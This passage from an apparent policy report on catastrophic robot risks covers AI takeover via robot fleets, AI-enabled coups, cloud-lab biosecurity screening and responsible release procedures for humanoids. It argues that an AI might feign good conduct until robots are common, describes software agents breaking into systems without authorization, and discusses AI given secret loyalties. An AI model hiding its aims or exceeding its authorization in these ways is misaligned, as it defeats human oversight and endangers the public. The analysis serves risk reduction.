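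Finally, the check disappears as robots improve, and a patient AI system would have reason to behave well until then. Years of good conduct while robots were scarce would therefore be poor evidence of how it would act once they were common. People would probably keep building robots in the meantime because they are profitable. Binder thinks that if some countries banned them, others would get rich by allowing them.

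Whether AI systems would act against their makers' wishes at all is a separate question. In 2026, software agents entered real systems without authorization, as in the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that the evaluation group METR examined in August. These cases are evidence about how software agents behave, not about robots.

Testing a model before release may not show what it could do with a body. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "embodiment gain" for the improvement in a model's capabilities when someone connects it to physical sensors and actuators. A developer might test a language model thoroughly, conclude that it can do little physical harm and release it. Another company could then use it to control a thousand warehouse robots, where the same model could injure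 someone if it held a false belief or a user tricked it.

Goemans and colleagues discuss embodiment gain as a limit that may emerge in the coming years, but do not measure it. The gain is probably small at present, because a clumsy robot limits what even a clever model can do. It could rise quickly if hardware improved, even without better models. An assessment of whether an AI system could survive without people would therefore need to consider all the robots it could control, including those built by other companies.

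### Robot soldiers and police

A small group of people might try to use robots in the same way. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, stage a coup, possibly in an established democracy. They thought the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

Their argument begins with the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, police to make arrests and officials to carry out decisions, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow, but commanders of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of robots that obeyed every order from a few people would have no commanders who could refuse. AI systems could also replace many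 of the officials.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an 80,000 Hours interview, describes three ways such a coup might happen. Plotters could subvert an existing army's robots, a company or other private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks on power step by step. Someone who helped develop the AI systems might also give them secret loyalties, so that they behaved normally until a particular person gave an order.

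Robots would probably matter more for keeping power than for taking it. A coup can succeed with a few thousand troops at the right buildings, but holding a hostile country takes far more. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested at least 20 troops or police for every 1,000 residents, or a million for a country of 50 million people. If each robot could work all three daily shifts, about 330,000 might do the same job. That is many times the number of humanoids in existence, and none of today's models could do police work unaided. But building that many would take roughly one to three months at the production rates that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

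Soldiers' refusals may be a less reliable safeguard than this argument implies. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The army replaced him, and the troops he had commanded were among those that opened fire. Elected leaders have also dismantled democracies by winning over judges, officials and police officers. But a ruler takes a risk each time he replaces a general who refuses, and robots would remove that risk. Robots would therefore add more to the danger in countries where armed forces might refuse an order than in countries where they already obey any order.

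A robot army would also depend on a new group of people who could refuse to cooperate. They would repair and charge the robots, write their updates and guard the digital keys that authorise their orders. The army might need tens of thousands of technicians, and a strike by them could disable it within weeks. Like protection against an AI takeover, this protection depends on closure, and it weakens once robots repair other robots. Perhaps only a dozen people would hold the keys, and a ruler could choose them for their loyalty or threaten their families.

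A government could reduce the danger by buying robots from several makers and dividing control among separate commands, so that no single group could direct them all. It could also require military robots to refuse clearly illegal orders. A robot that did so reliably would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But somebody has to decide which orders count as illegal, and that person would be an obvious target for anyone planning a coup.

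To do without human helpers, the plotters would have to give AI systems control of weapons, communications and planning, with hardly anyone left to check what the systems did. If those systems had unintended aims, the plotters would already have given them most of what they needed to take over. The two routes therefore overlap, and some measures that prevent one would also help prevent the other.

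### From one country to the rest of the world

A coup in one country would not normally be a global catastrophe, but it could become one if the new rulers killed enormous numbers of people, or if they came to dominate other countries and could not be removed.

Automation could make rulers less accountable even without a coup. Binder points out that governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some hold over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people more easily, and he suggests that "full automation could make every state a petrostate". Perlo and colleagues make a similar point about employers, who would have less reason to respond to workers they no longer needed. They also warn that robots in homes and streets could let officials watch people constantly and use what they learned to suppress dissent. However, Norway has remained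 a democracy despite its oil wealth, so existing institutions may survive citizens' loss of economic bargaining power, at least for a time.

Rapid growth could then turn a domestic advantage into an international one. If a country with a fifth of the world's industry doubled its output every year while all the others doubled theirs every two years, after four years it would produce as much as the rest of the world combined. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether one country could outgrow all the others in this way, and why authoritarian states might have an edge. One possible reason is that they can clear land and approve construction quickly. China can build a factory in less than half the time it takes in most Western countries, which suggests that such differences matter, though good suppliers and experienced builders also help explain its speed.

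Four years is long enough for other countries to respond. They could copy the technology, block exports of ores and chips, form an alliance or attack the factories, which would be large and impossible to hide. An attack could start a war large enough to be a catastrophe itself. A country that relied on foreign chips would be especially easy to stop, so closure matters at the national level too.

If one group won control of the world, robots could help it stay in power much longer than past tyrannies, which ended through mutiny, popular revolt, foreign conquest or succession struggles. Obedient robots would remove the danger of mutiny and make revolt nearly hopeless, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Succession would remain a problem, because several people might claim command of the robots after the ruler died. A ruler could try to prevent such a dispute by writing the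 rules of succession into the machines or by leaving an AI system in command.

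## Robotic laboratories and dangerous biological or chemical agents

The robots in an automated laboratory are a concern because they could help someone make a dangerous chemical agent, or a pathogen that would spread by itself. They are mostly arms, pumps and conveyor tracks that move small amounts of liquid between instruments, and they could hardly hurt anyone by force.

Making a biological weapon has usually required laboratory skill as well as information. Laboratory work often fails for reasons that written protocols don't mention, and scientists learn to avoid these failures through practice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. If robots did the manual work and an AI system designed the experiments,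 a less skilled group might get further.

A "cloud lab" is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. The customer describes an experiment in code, and software turns the description into commands for the instruments. Robots carry samples from one instrument to the next, and the customer receives the data. Transcriptic, founded in 2012 and later renamed Strateos, was one of the first companies to offer this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described its "workcells" as enclosed laboratories about the size of a parking space, each with some 20 devices.

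### GPT-5 in a Boston laboratory

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a cloud lab in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5's harmless task was to find a cheaper way to use material extracted from cells, instead of living cells, to make a fluorescent protein that biologists use as a standard test.

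GPT-5 proposed recipes for a plastic plate with 384 wells, enough to test 78 mixtures four times each. A program checked that the laboratory could physically carry out the design, and other software converted it into instructions for the robots. The robots mixed the ingredients, incubated them and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures, or about 160 a day. The best one produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the lowest previously published cost.

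Ginkgo's staff still did a good deal of the work. They prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. When copies of the same mixture gave very different results in the first round, the staff changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. They bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, improved the cell extract, and later gave the model internet access and a copy of the leading paper on the problem. The $422 figure also comes from reactions in small tubes, not the robots' 384-well plates, and staff ran the tube reactions by hand in at least one round. Smith and colleagues do not separate the model's contribution from these improvements, so the experiment is better evidence that an AI system can direct routine laboratory work than that it can do without biologists.

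The project is still an example of embodiment gain, because GPT-5 could not have tested any mixtures without the laboratory. It also shows where safeguards could go. The checking program tested whether each design was feasible, and GPT-5 could use only ingredients on a list that people controlled. A laboratory could also check designs for danger at that step and keep hazardous materials off the list.

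Ginkgo has since opened a cloud lab to outside customers. Its press release, *Ginkgo Bioworks Launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab Powered by Autonomous Lab Infrastructure* (Barchart), advertises more than 70 instruments and an AI agent that reads a protocol in ordinary language, assesses whether the robots can run it, and estimates the price. A competitor, Emerald Cloud Lab, offers remote control of more than 200 instruments and promises in its *ECL Catalog* to start experiments within 24 hours of submission.

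### How many cloud labs there are and whom they serve

RAND, an American research institute, counted 15 cloud-lab organisations worldwide in 2025. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this number is too high for most purposes, because most of the 15 seem to be private companies' internal systems. By the essay's count, only a handful sell services to outside scientists.

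A company that runs experiments only for its own staff has to guard against misuse by employees and intruders, while a commercial laboratory has to find out who its customers are and what they want. Commercial laboratories currently seem to do this largely through conversation. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, each company has its own software for describing experiments, and customers usually need the company's help to get a protocol working. Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist quoted in the essay, compares the process to starting "a client relationship" rather than opening an account.

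*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), written for a European network of arms control research institutes, is less reassuring. It warns that limited screening might not deter a motivated customer who could hide their identity and intentions. It also finds that large, established organisations in chemistry and biology generally know their legal duties well, while start-ups often have few or no compliance staff. How carefully a cloud lab checks its customers may therefore depend on which company runs it.

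### Whether automation raises or lowers the risk

A 2024 report by the US Department of Homeland Security said that people who wanted to make biological or chemical weapons still struggled to get access to laboratories, but that cloud labs could let them develop components in secret, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Brockmann and colleagues add that a state might use a commercial laboratory to hide a weapons programme even if it had the equipment to do the work itself. They think a cloud lab would help with only some of the steps in most cases.

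The small scale of the work limits the danger from chemical weapons, because chemicals do not multiply and killing millions of people would take very large quantities. Even if every well in the GPT-5 project had been full, six months of reactions would have totalled less than four litres. This limit does not apply to pathogens, which multiply, or to information. A laboratory could do more harm by producing data that helps somebody design a worse weapon than by making the weapon itself. The forum essay acknowledges this danger but does not rank cloud labs among the most urgent biological risks.

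The essay argues that cloud labs are less of a concern than contract research companies, where people carry out experiments for paying customers. Cloud labs suit experiments that repeat one procedure thousands of times, while much of the work that worries biosecurity experts is done in small, customised batches, which contract research companies are better suited to produce. Automation may also make misuse easier to detect. Every command to a robot passes through software that can record it, whereas a person working alone at a bench may leave no record. A cloud lab's customers have contracts and bank accounts, and a government could inspect a handful of facilities much more easily than thousands of ordinary laboratories.

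These are good reasons to think the risk is low today, but they may not last. Ginkgo's plain-language agent is meant to remove some of the inconvenience that now forces customers to talk to staff. Records help only if somebody examines them before an outbreak starts, because nobody can recall a pathogen afterward. Automation will probably lower the risk where companies check experiments before running them, and raise it where they run whatever customers send.

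### Four safeguards for a cloud lab

A laboratory can first check that a customer exists, works where they claim to work and has a plausible reason for the experiment. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier system, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, in which research institutions vouch for their own members. The system is designed for AI tools that predict and design proteins, but it would work equally well for a laboratory. It would be hardest on legitimate scientists at new companies or in countries with few recognised institutions, because nobody could easily vouch for them.

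The laboratory can also check the genetic material in an experiment, using software that compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and flags any match. The forum essay recommends screening the protocol as well, because the same material can be harmless in one experiment and dangerous in another. Gault, who built a prototype protocol-screening tool at a 2026 hackathon, argues that reviewers should assess the whole workflow instead of each step. In that prototype, a language model can comment on the findings of fixed rules but cannot overrule them without leaving a trace. Nobody has shown how well the approach works in a commercial laboratory.

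A person then has to review whatever the software flags, and false alarms can make this expensive. Suppose a company receives a million requests, one of which is malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms for one real threat. At half an hour each, the false alarms would take about 5,000 hours to review, or roughly two and a half years for one full-time employee. Reviewers with that workload may start approving requests without much thought. Information about customers can shorten the work, because a flagged request from a known vaccine laboratory takes less time to resolve than one from an unknown company.

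Finally, the laboratory can keep logs that outsiders can audit. A useful log would record who requested an experiment, what the robots did, which warnings appeared and who approved the work despite them. An auditor could then see whether staff routinely ignored warnings, and investigators could trace the source of a dangerous sample. The laboratory should store the log where neither the customer nor an AI system directing the experiments can alter it.

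### How gene-synthesis companies began to screen orders

Companies that make DNA to order have used most of these checks for years. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Any laboratory that buys DNA this way, automated or not, depends on a supplier that can refuse the order.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised a virus and showed that the technology could be misused. In the mid-2000s private groups developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily, and suppliers then formed consortia to share standards. The best known, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, dates from 2009. The American government issued its own voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023.

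When a sequence raises concern, a supplier in the consortium investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, calls this arrangement useful but "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from one that does not. This common weakness of self-regulation explains why DNA suppliers are asking the government to regulate them.

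Nobody seems to have a reliable current figure for how much of the market screens its orders. The consortium has long put its members' share at about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, but that is an industry estimate of capacity, not of the number of companies. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an article for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that more than 80 percent of companies should screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that fewer do so now.

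Monrad and colleagues also want 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If that target applied only to the companies that screen, and both it and the 80 percent target for screening were only just met, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). The other 28 percent would pose a much greater risk if a malicious buyer could identify them, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep buyers unsure which suppliers they are.

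### What governments now require

The United States first tied federal funding to screening in April 2024, when a White House framework required scientists with life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. A new administration ordered a replacement in May 2025. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

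Under the new policy, grant recipients must buy from certified suppliers, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, whereas the 2024 framework largely relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

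Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer. The policy does not require this, because it binds only people and organisations that receive federal research money.

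Two bills in Congress would extend the screening duty to the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. It would also establish audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to get dangerous orders past a supplier (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes the bill's main provisions). A House bill followed in August. The NTI article expresses hope for a combined law early in the next Congress (which begins in January 2027).

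Screening is even less consistent across the world. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers have no legal duty to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to comply to sell to American customers. A supplier with only local customers would still have little reason to change.

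Rules on DNA orders also do not specify who should check the experiments a cloud lab runs. Export controls already restrict the transfer of some sensitive equipment, software and knowledge. The 43 participants in the Australia Group, an informal forum, coordinate their export controls related to chemical and biological weapons. But a customer in one country can direct robots in another without shipping anything, and companies may not know which controls apply. Brockmann and colleagues recommend that governments write guidance for cloud labs and contact them directly, which should be manageable while there are so few labs.

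Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that DNA screening was necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and preparing hospitals for a pandemic. Both would save lives even if every check on a laboratory failed, and would be just as useful against a natural outbreak.

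## Responsible innovation as a working procedure

Companies began to screen DNA orders only after scientists had synthesised a virus. Responsible innovation is an attempt to ask about harm earlier, while engineers can still change a product cheaply. It has a well-known framework, a trial in climate research and several standards for robots. Its developers were thinking of harms much smaller than a global catastrophe, so a robot company would have to adapt it.

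### The framework and its trial in climate research

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published the framework in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, called it the field's "gold standard" in *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014). It has four parts:

- Anticipation means asking what a technology could lead to, including uses its developers do not intend.
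- Reflexivity means that developers examine their own assumptions and motives, and the limits of what they know.
- Inclusion means consulting outsiders, especially the people who would bear the harm.
- Responsiveness means changing the project, or stopping it, because of what the other three turn up.

The authors developed these ideas while working alongside a British geoengineering project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Its scientists were studying whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth. They planned a small outdoor test that would pump water up a one-kilometre hose hanging from a balloon. The water was harmless, but the test was a step towards equipment that could alter the planet's climate.

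The project's public funders decided that the test should first pass a "stage gate", a checkpoint where a project can be delayed or stopped. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, an independent panel judged the team's answers to a list of criteria, then advised the funders whether the test should go ahead and on what conditions.

The panel met in June 2011 and was satisfied that the test would be safe and legal. It wanted more work on the other three criteria: explaining the project's purpose clearly, describing possible applications and keeping them under review, and finding out what the public and other interested groups thought. The funders postponed the test that September. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for geoengineering and a patent application that two people connected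 with the project had filed for similar equipment. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

The trial shows that a review can hold up a project that has already passed its safety checks. It is weaker evidence that the review caused the cancellation, since the patent dispute might have been enough to end the project. Macnaghten also chaired the panel, so the case was not a fully independent test of his framework. The funders could delay the trial because they controlled the money. A company building humanoids with investors' money has no such funder, so it would have to give someone else the power to stop it.

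### Standards written for robots

In September 2010 two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought together experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to write principles for robotics. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the resulting five rules and seven "high-level messages". The rules are for people who design, sell and use robots. The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots not to harm anyone, partly because a robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm.

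Under the five rules, nobody should design a robot mainly as a weapon, except for national security. Robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law, and should be safe and secure. Designers should not use a robot's apparent emotions to exploit vulnerable people. People should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. The national security exception exempts armed forces, the most likely buyers of robots meant to kill, from the first rule. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, suggests that the principles may also need to separate the ethics of designing a robot from the ethics of using one.

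British Standard BS 8611 gives designers a more detailed method. Designers list a robot's physical, psychological and social hazards, all of which the standard treats as ethical hazards, then choose a way to reduce each risk and a way to check that it worked. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, in 2016. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) counts 20 hazards in that edition, under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Its replacement (BSI, 2023) revises the table of hazards.

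One hazard in the standard's first edition is a robot that trusts the wrong person, which could leave it under "malign or inadequate human control", according to the trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017). This describes the hijacking of a fleet fairly well. But the standard also has a general principle that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human doing the same thing, which could mislead a company with a large fleet. Suppose a human carer drops one patient in 10,000 lifts and a robot drops one in 20,000. The robot meets this principle, but carers make their mistakes separately, while one bad update could make every robot drop its patient on the same morning.

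BS 8611 is also only guidance, and a company cannot claim to comply with it. Published examples of its effect on real products are hard to find. *RoboTed* (2020) demonstrates an ethical risk assessment, but on an imaginary robot teddy bear.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, has a series of standards numbered from 7000. IEEE 7000 is a procedure for turning ethical concerns into design requirements, and IEEE 7001 covers transparency, such as whether an investigator can find out why a robot acted as it did. IEEE (2021) added a shared vocabulary for roboticists and ethicists. IEEE 7009, which sets out methods for designing fail-safe mechanisms (IEEE, 2024), is probably the most useful for preventing fleet-wide failures.

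### Steps for releasing a humanoid

The table below adapts the framework for a company that plans to sell a general-purpose humanoid to homes and workplaces. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it.

| Step | Who does it | Document | Finding that should stop or change the product | Sign that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the product | Chief engineer and sales director | Statement of uses, shared systems and planned numbers | One person could command every robot without a second approval | The review starts after the design is fixed |
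| Anticipate harm | Safety and security engineers | Scenarios, each with the number of robots and people it could reach | One fault could make many robots dangerous and disable the means of stopping them | Every scenario is a minor accident |
| Examine assumptions | Staff from other projects | List of assumptions and the evidence for each | Safety depends on something nobody has checked | The project's managers review their own work |
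| Include outsiders | Paid panel of users, bystanders, emergency services and security researchers | Their published objections and the company's replies | People near the robot cannot avoid or stop it | Outsiders comment but have no influence |
| Decide on release | Board whose pay does not depend on the launch | Signed decision with conditions | A serious objection has no adequate answer | Nobody can name a decision that the process changed |
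| Review after release | Incident team that can halt sales and updates | Incident log and dated reviews | The fleet or its uses outgrow what the board approved | Conditions lapse without anyone noticing |

The first step has to come before the company orders factory tools and signs contracts with suppliers, because every change after that is expensive. It should cover the planned number of robots as well as the initial number, since a single update server that is acceptable for 5,000 robots could be reckless for five million.

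For the second step, engineers could use the hazards in BS 8611 as a checklist, then look for dangerous commands with system-theoretic process analysis. They also need to estimate how widely each scenario could cause harm, so that a long list of minor hazards, such as trapped fingers, does not distract them from a hijacked update server.

The San Francisco blackout exposed Waymo's untested assumption that requests to its remote assistants would stay near their usual number. Someone from another team might have asked what would happen if hundreds of cars requested help at once. The problem is easy to see in hindsight, though, and a real list of assumptions would include dozens that turn out to be fine.

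Outsiders can also identify a problem and be ignored. By August 2023 San Francisco's fire department had recorded robotaxis getting in its way dozens of times, but state regulators voted that month to let Waymo and a competitor expand their services. A company should therefore have to answer each serious objection in writing, and the release board should see the objection itself, not only a manager's summary.

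The release board should keep a record of what the process changed. If the board has approved ten products without changing any, it is more likely that the reviews came too late or that nobody wanted to cause a delay than that the designs were all excellent. An outside auditor could quickly check whether the process affects decisions by asking for three that it changed and the documents that led to those changes.

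The board's approval should specify how many robots the company can sell and for what uses. If the board approved 10,000 robots for warehouses, the company should need its approval again before selling 100,000 or putting them in hospitals. This is the most valuable step for preventing a catastrophe, because a fleet can become dangerous just by growing.

### One decision: customers' own control software

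Suppose the company has to decide whether customers may install their own software to control the robot. Research laboratories buy many of today's humanoids and often want to do this. Boden and colleagues worried about a similar question in 2010. They strongly favoured open-source software, but asked what would happen when "script kiddies", people who run attack programs written by others, got hold of robots. They thought the field needed outside advice on this question.

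The engineers start with two scenarios: a customer removes the robot's safety checks and it hurts somebody, or a popular program contains a flaw or gets a malicious update from its author. Suppose there are 100,000 robots, 2 percent of owners install their own software, and half of those use the same program. A bad update to that program would reach 1,000 robots. A bad update from the company could reach the 98,000 that still run its software, so the company's update system is still by far the larger danger. If the fleet grew to 100 million and the proportions stayed the same, the popular program would run on a million robots, and the answer might have to change.

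Staff from another project then question the reasons for keeping the software locked. A lock keeps out ordinary customers better than skilled attackers, as the security flaws in Unitree's robots showed. It also leaves the company, or whoever can give it orders, in command of nearly the whole fleet. If a small group tried to use the robots to seize power, owners who could replace the software would have a way to disobey. One flaw is also less likely to stop every robot if they run different programs.

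A compromise that lets customers change everything except the software that teaches the robot to avoid harm may not be enough. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) reports three experiments in which it was "remarkably easy" to make a robot built to act ethically behave competitively or aggressively. A robot that can work out which action would hurt a person already has what it needs to choose that action. A separate device that limits speed and force would be a better safeguard, because it does not need to understand people.

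The outside panel includes researchers, who want full access, and warehouse workers, who want to know whether the robot beside them still behaves as it did in training. BS 8611 recommends that designers and operators of robots that learn should be able to identify individual machines whose behaviour has changed. The company could likewise identify altered robots with a coloured light that customers cannot turn off.

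On this evidence, the board should allow customer software on research and industrial models under these conditions:

1. Customer software cannot change the limits on speed and force.
2. Somebody has to press a switch on the robot to install it, so an intruder cannot do so remotely on thousands of robots.
3. The altered robot loses the digital keys that let it send commands to other robots.
4. The customer registers as the person responsible for it.
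5. The board reconsiders when any one program runs on more than 1,000 robots.

If testers can get past the speed and force limits using only a customer's access, the company should not release the feature until it has fixed the flaw. It should keep the home model locked for now, because children and visitors have not agreed to be part of an experiment. Registration would not settle every dispute, since Boden and colleagues expected designers and users to share liability when a design flaw and a user's changes together cause an accident.

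These conditions would not stop a determined criminal. A slow, gentle robot can still carry a bomb, and someone with tools could remove the limiter. But killing millions of people by altering robots one at a time would be impractical, so the remaining danger is mostly a matter for the police. The decision would be harder if robots could install customer software from an online shop, because the shop would give attackers a new way to reach the whole fleet.

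### Whether the method suits catastrophic risks

Brundage thought that general frameworks for responsible innovation might help reduce catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies, but might be insufficient over longer periods. He told Beckstead that technology assessment often looks at median cases, whereas existential risk concerns the worst ones. He also knew of no framework that could handle very small, unorganised groups capable of threatening humanity's survival. People in his field mostly studied current laboratory work, and tended to explain apocalyptic predictions as a social phenomenon rather than try to prevent the dangers they described.

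These were the 2014 impressions of a student who later worked on AI policy at OpenAI, but the standards published since then give little reason to think he was wrong. BS 8611, for example, groups hazards under four headings by kind, not size.

The field's distrust of forecasts has one advantage. Brundage explained that many of his colleagues preferred institutions that could adapt to a range of futures over plans for a specific one. This preference makes sense for robots, because analysts have badly mispredicted even a single year's humanoid sales. If a company has to stop and reassess at 50,000 robots and again at 500,000, it does not need to know in advance what five million will do.

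People can adapt, however, only if they have time and can correct their mistakes. A country that slowly comes to depend on robots for its harvests might notice and keep some older tractors. A spreading pathogen would leave no time to adapt and no way to undo the mistake. Separate reviews can also miss a danger that many companies create together. If twenty makers each supply 5 percent of a country's hospital robots, each can truthfully report that the country does not depend on its product, even though the hospitals could not function without robots. Someone outside the companies would have to track how much the hospitals depend on robots overall.

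That would probably be a government's job. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, studied how people involved in governing new technologies see risks of this size. From late 2019 through 2020, they interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people in companies and campaign groups. Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes, and they then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

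Most interviewees doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. Some blamed competition between states, short budget cycles and the news. Others thought lawmakers had no time, and one compared them to "single parents with three jobs". But many believed individuals could still make a difference. One described helping a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which led to significant funding for ethics research, although the member of Congress took little interest in the subject.

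The interviewees were most hopeful about measures outside government, such as standards and codes of conduct. They did not raise, unprompted, the idea of new public bodies to represent future generations, a favourite proposal among scholars. They disagreed about whether to use the term "global catastrophic risk" at all. One said it scared senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", while another looked forward to a time when he could use it with a general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper".

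Nathan and Hyams don't claim that these views are typical of policymakers. They recruited participants through trusted contacts and recommendations, which gave them access to some very senior people but may have favoured those already interested in the subject. The pandemic began partway through the study and changed at least one interviewee's answers. The study is still useful to a robot company that finds a danger it cannot handle alone. An official is more likely to act on a report about how many days a hospital could run without its robots than on one about the end of civilisation.

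### Whether engineers want the procedure to work

All of these steps rely on engineers to report what they know, including things their managers would prefer not to hear. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes "extrinsic" measures, which use rules or rewards to push AI researchers towards safer designs, from "intrinsic" ones, which make them want such designs. He argues that intrinsic measures matter at least as much, partly because whether rules work can depend on researchers' attitudes. For example, most dog owners clean up after their dogs even though the police rarely enforce the law, but a ban on burning the American flag might lead more people to burn flags in protest.

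Baum suggests several ways to influence what researchers want, such as building social norms, choosing messengers they respect and stigmatising harmful work. His argument is plausible, but his examples come from outside AI and do not show how large the effect would be in a company racing to release a product. An engineer's good intentions also achieve little if her manager can ignore her. The SPICE test modestly supports his argument, because the project's leader cancelled it without being ordered to by a regulator.

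A robot company could start by promoting the first engineer whose findings delay a launch, which would make others more willing to report problems. If she instead loses her bonus because the robot shipped late, her colleagues will probably not write down their doubts.

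## Engineering safeguards and testing them

Once engineers know how a robot could hurt people, they can remove the danger from its design, add a protective device, or warn people. International machine safety standards rank these measures in that order. A robot with weak motors stays weak whatever its software does. A protective device can break, and a warning works only if people read it, remember it and have time to act. The same order makes sense against an intruder, who might rewrite a robot's software from another country but cannot make its motors stronger. These measures do little about weapons, because buyers want weapons to be dangerous.

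### Less mass, force and speed

A moving robot has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. An 80-kilogram humanoid has 40 joules when walking at one metre a second and 160 at two metres a second. Halving its speed cuts the energy by three-quarters, while halving its mass cuts it only by half, so speed is often the best thing to limit. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The specification lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate, and engineers can use those figures to choose a robot's weight, padding and motors.

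Some makers already limit their robots' speed and strength. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot builds wheeled robots for hospitals and factories, says his machines move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip, according to Mint. But a robot that can lift a patient out of bed is strong enough to break an arm, and even a weak one can hurt somebody with a knife or a pan of boiling water. General-purpose humanoids will therefore need other safeguards.

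### Safe states for a robot on two legs

Cutting the power to a factory arm is usually safe because brakes lock its joints. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by adjusting its joints many times a second. If it loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", said Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore.

A fall can do far more damage than a collision at walking pace. If an 80-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules, nearly sixteen times the robot's energy while walking. Makers told the same reporter that they knew of nobody killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid, but this is weak evidence of safety because few humanoids work close to people yet. Those that the American company Agility has placed in a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a plexiglass cage.

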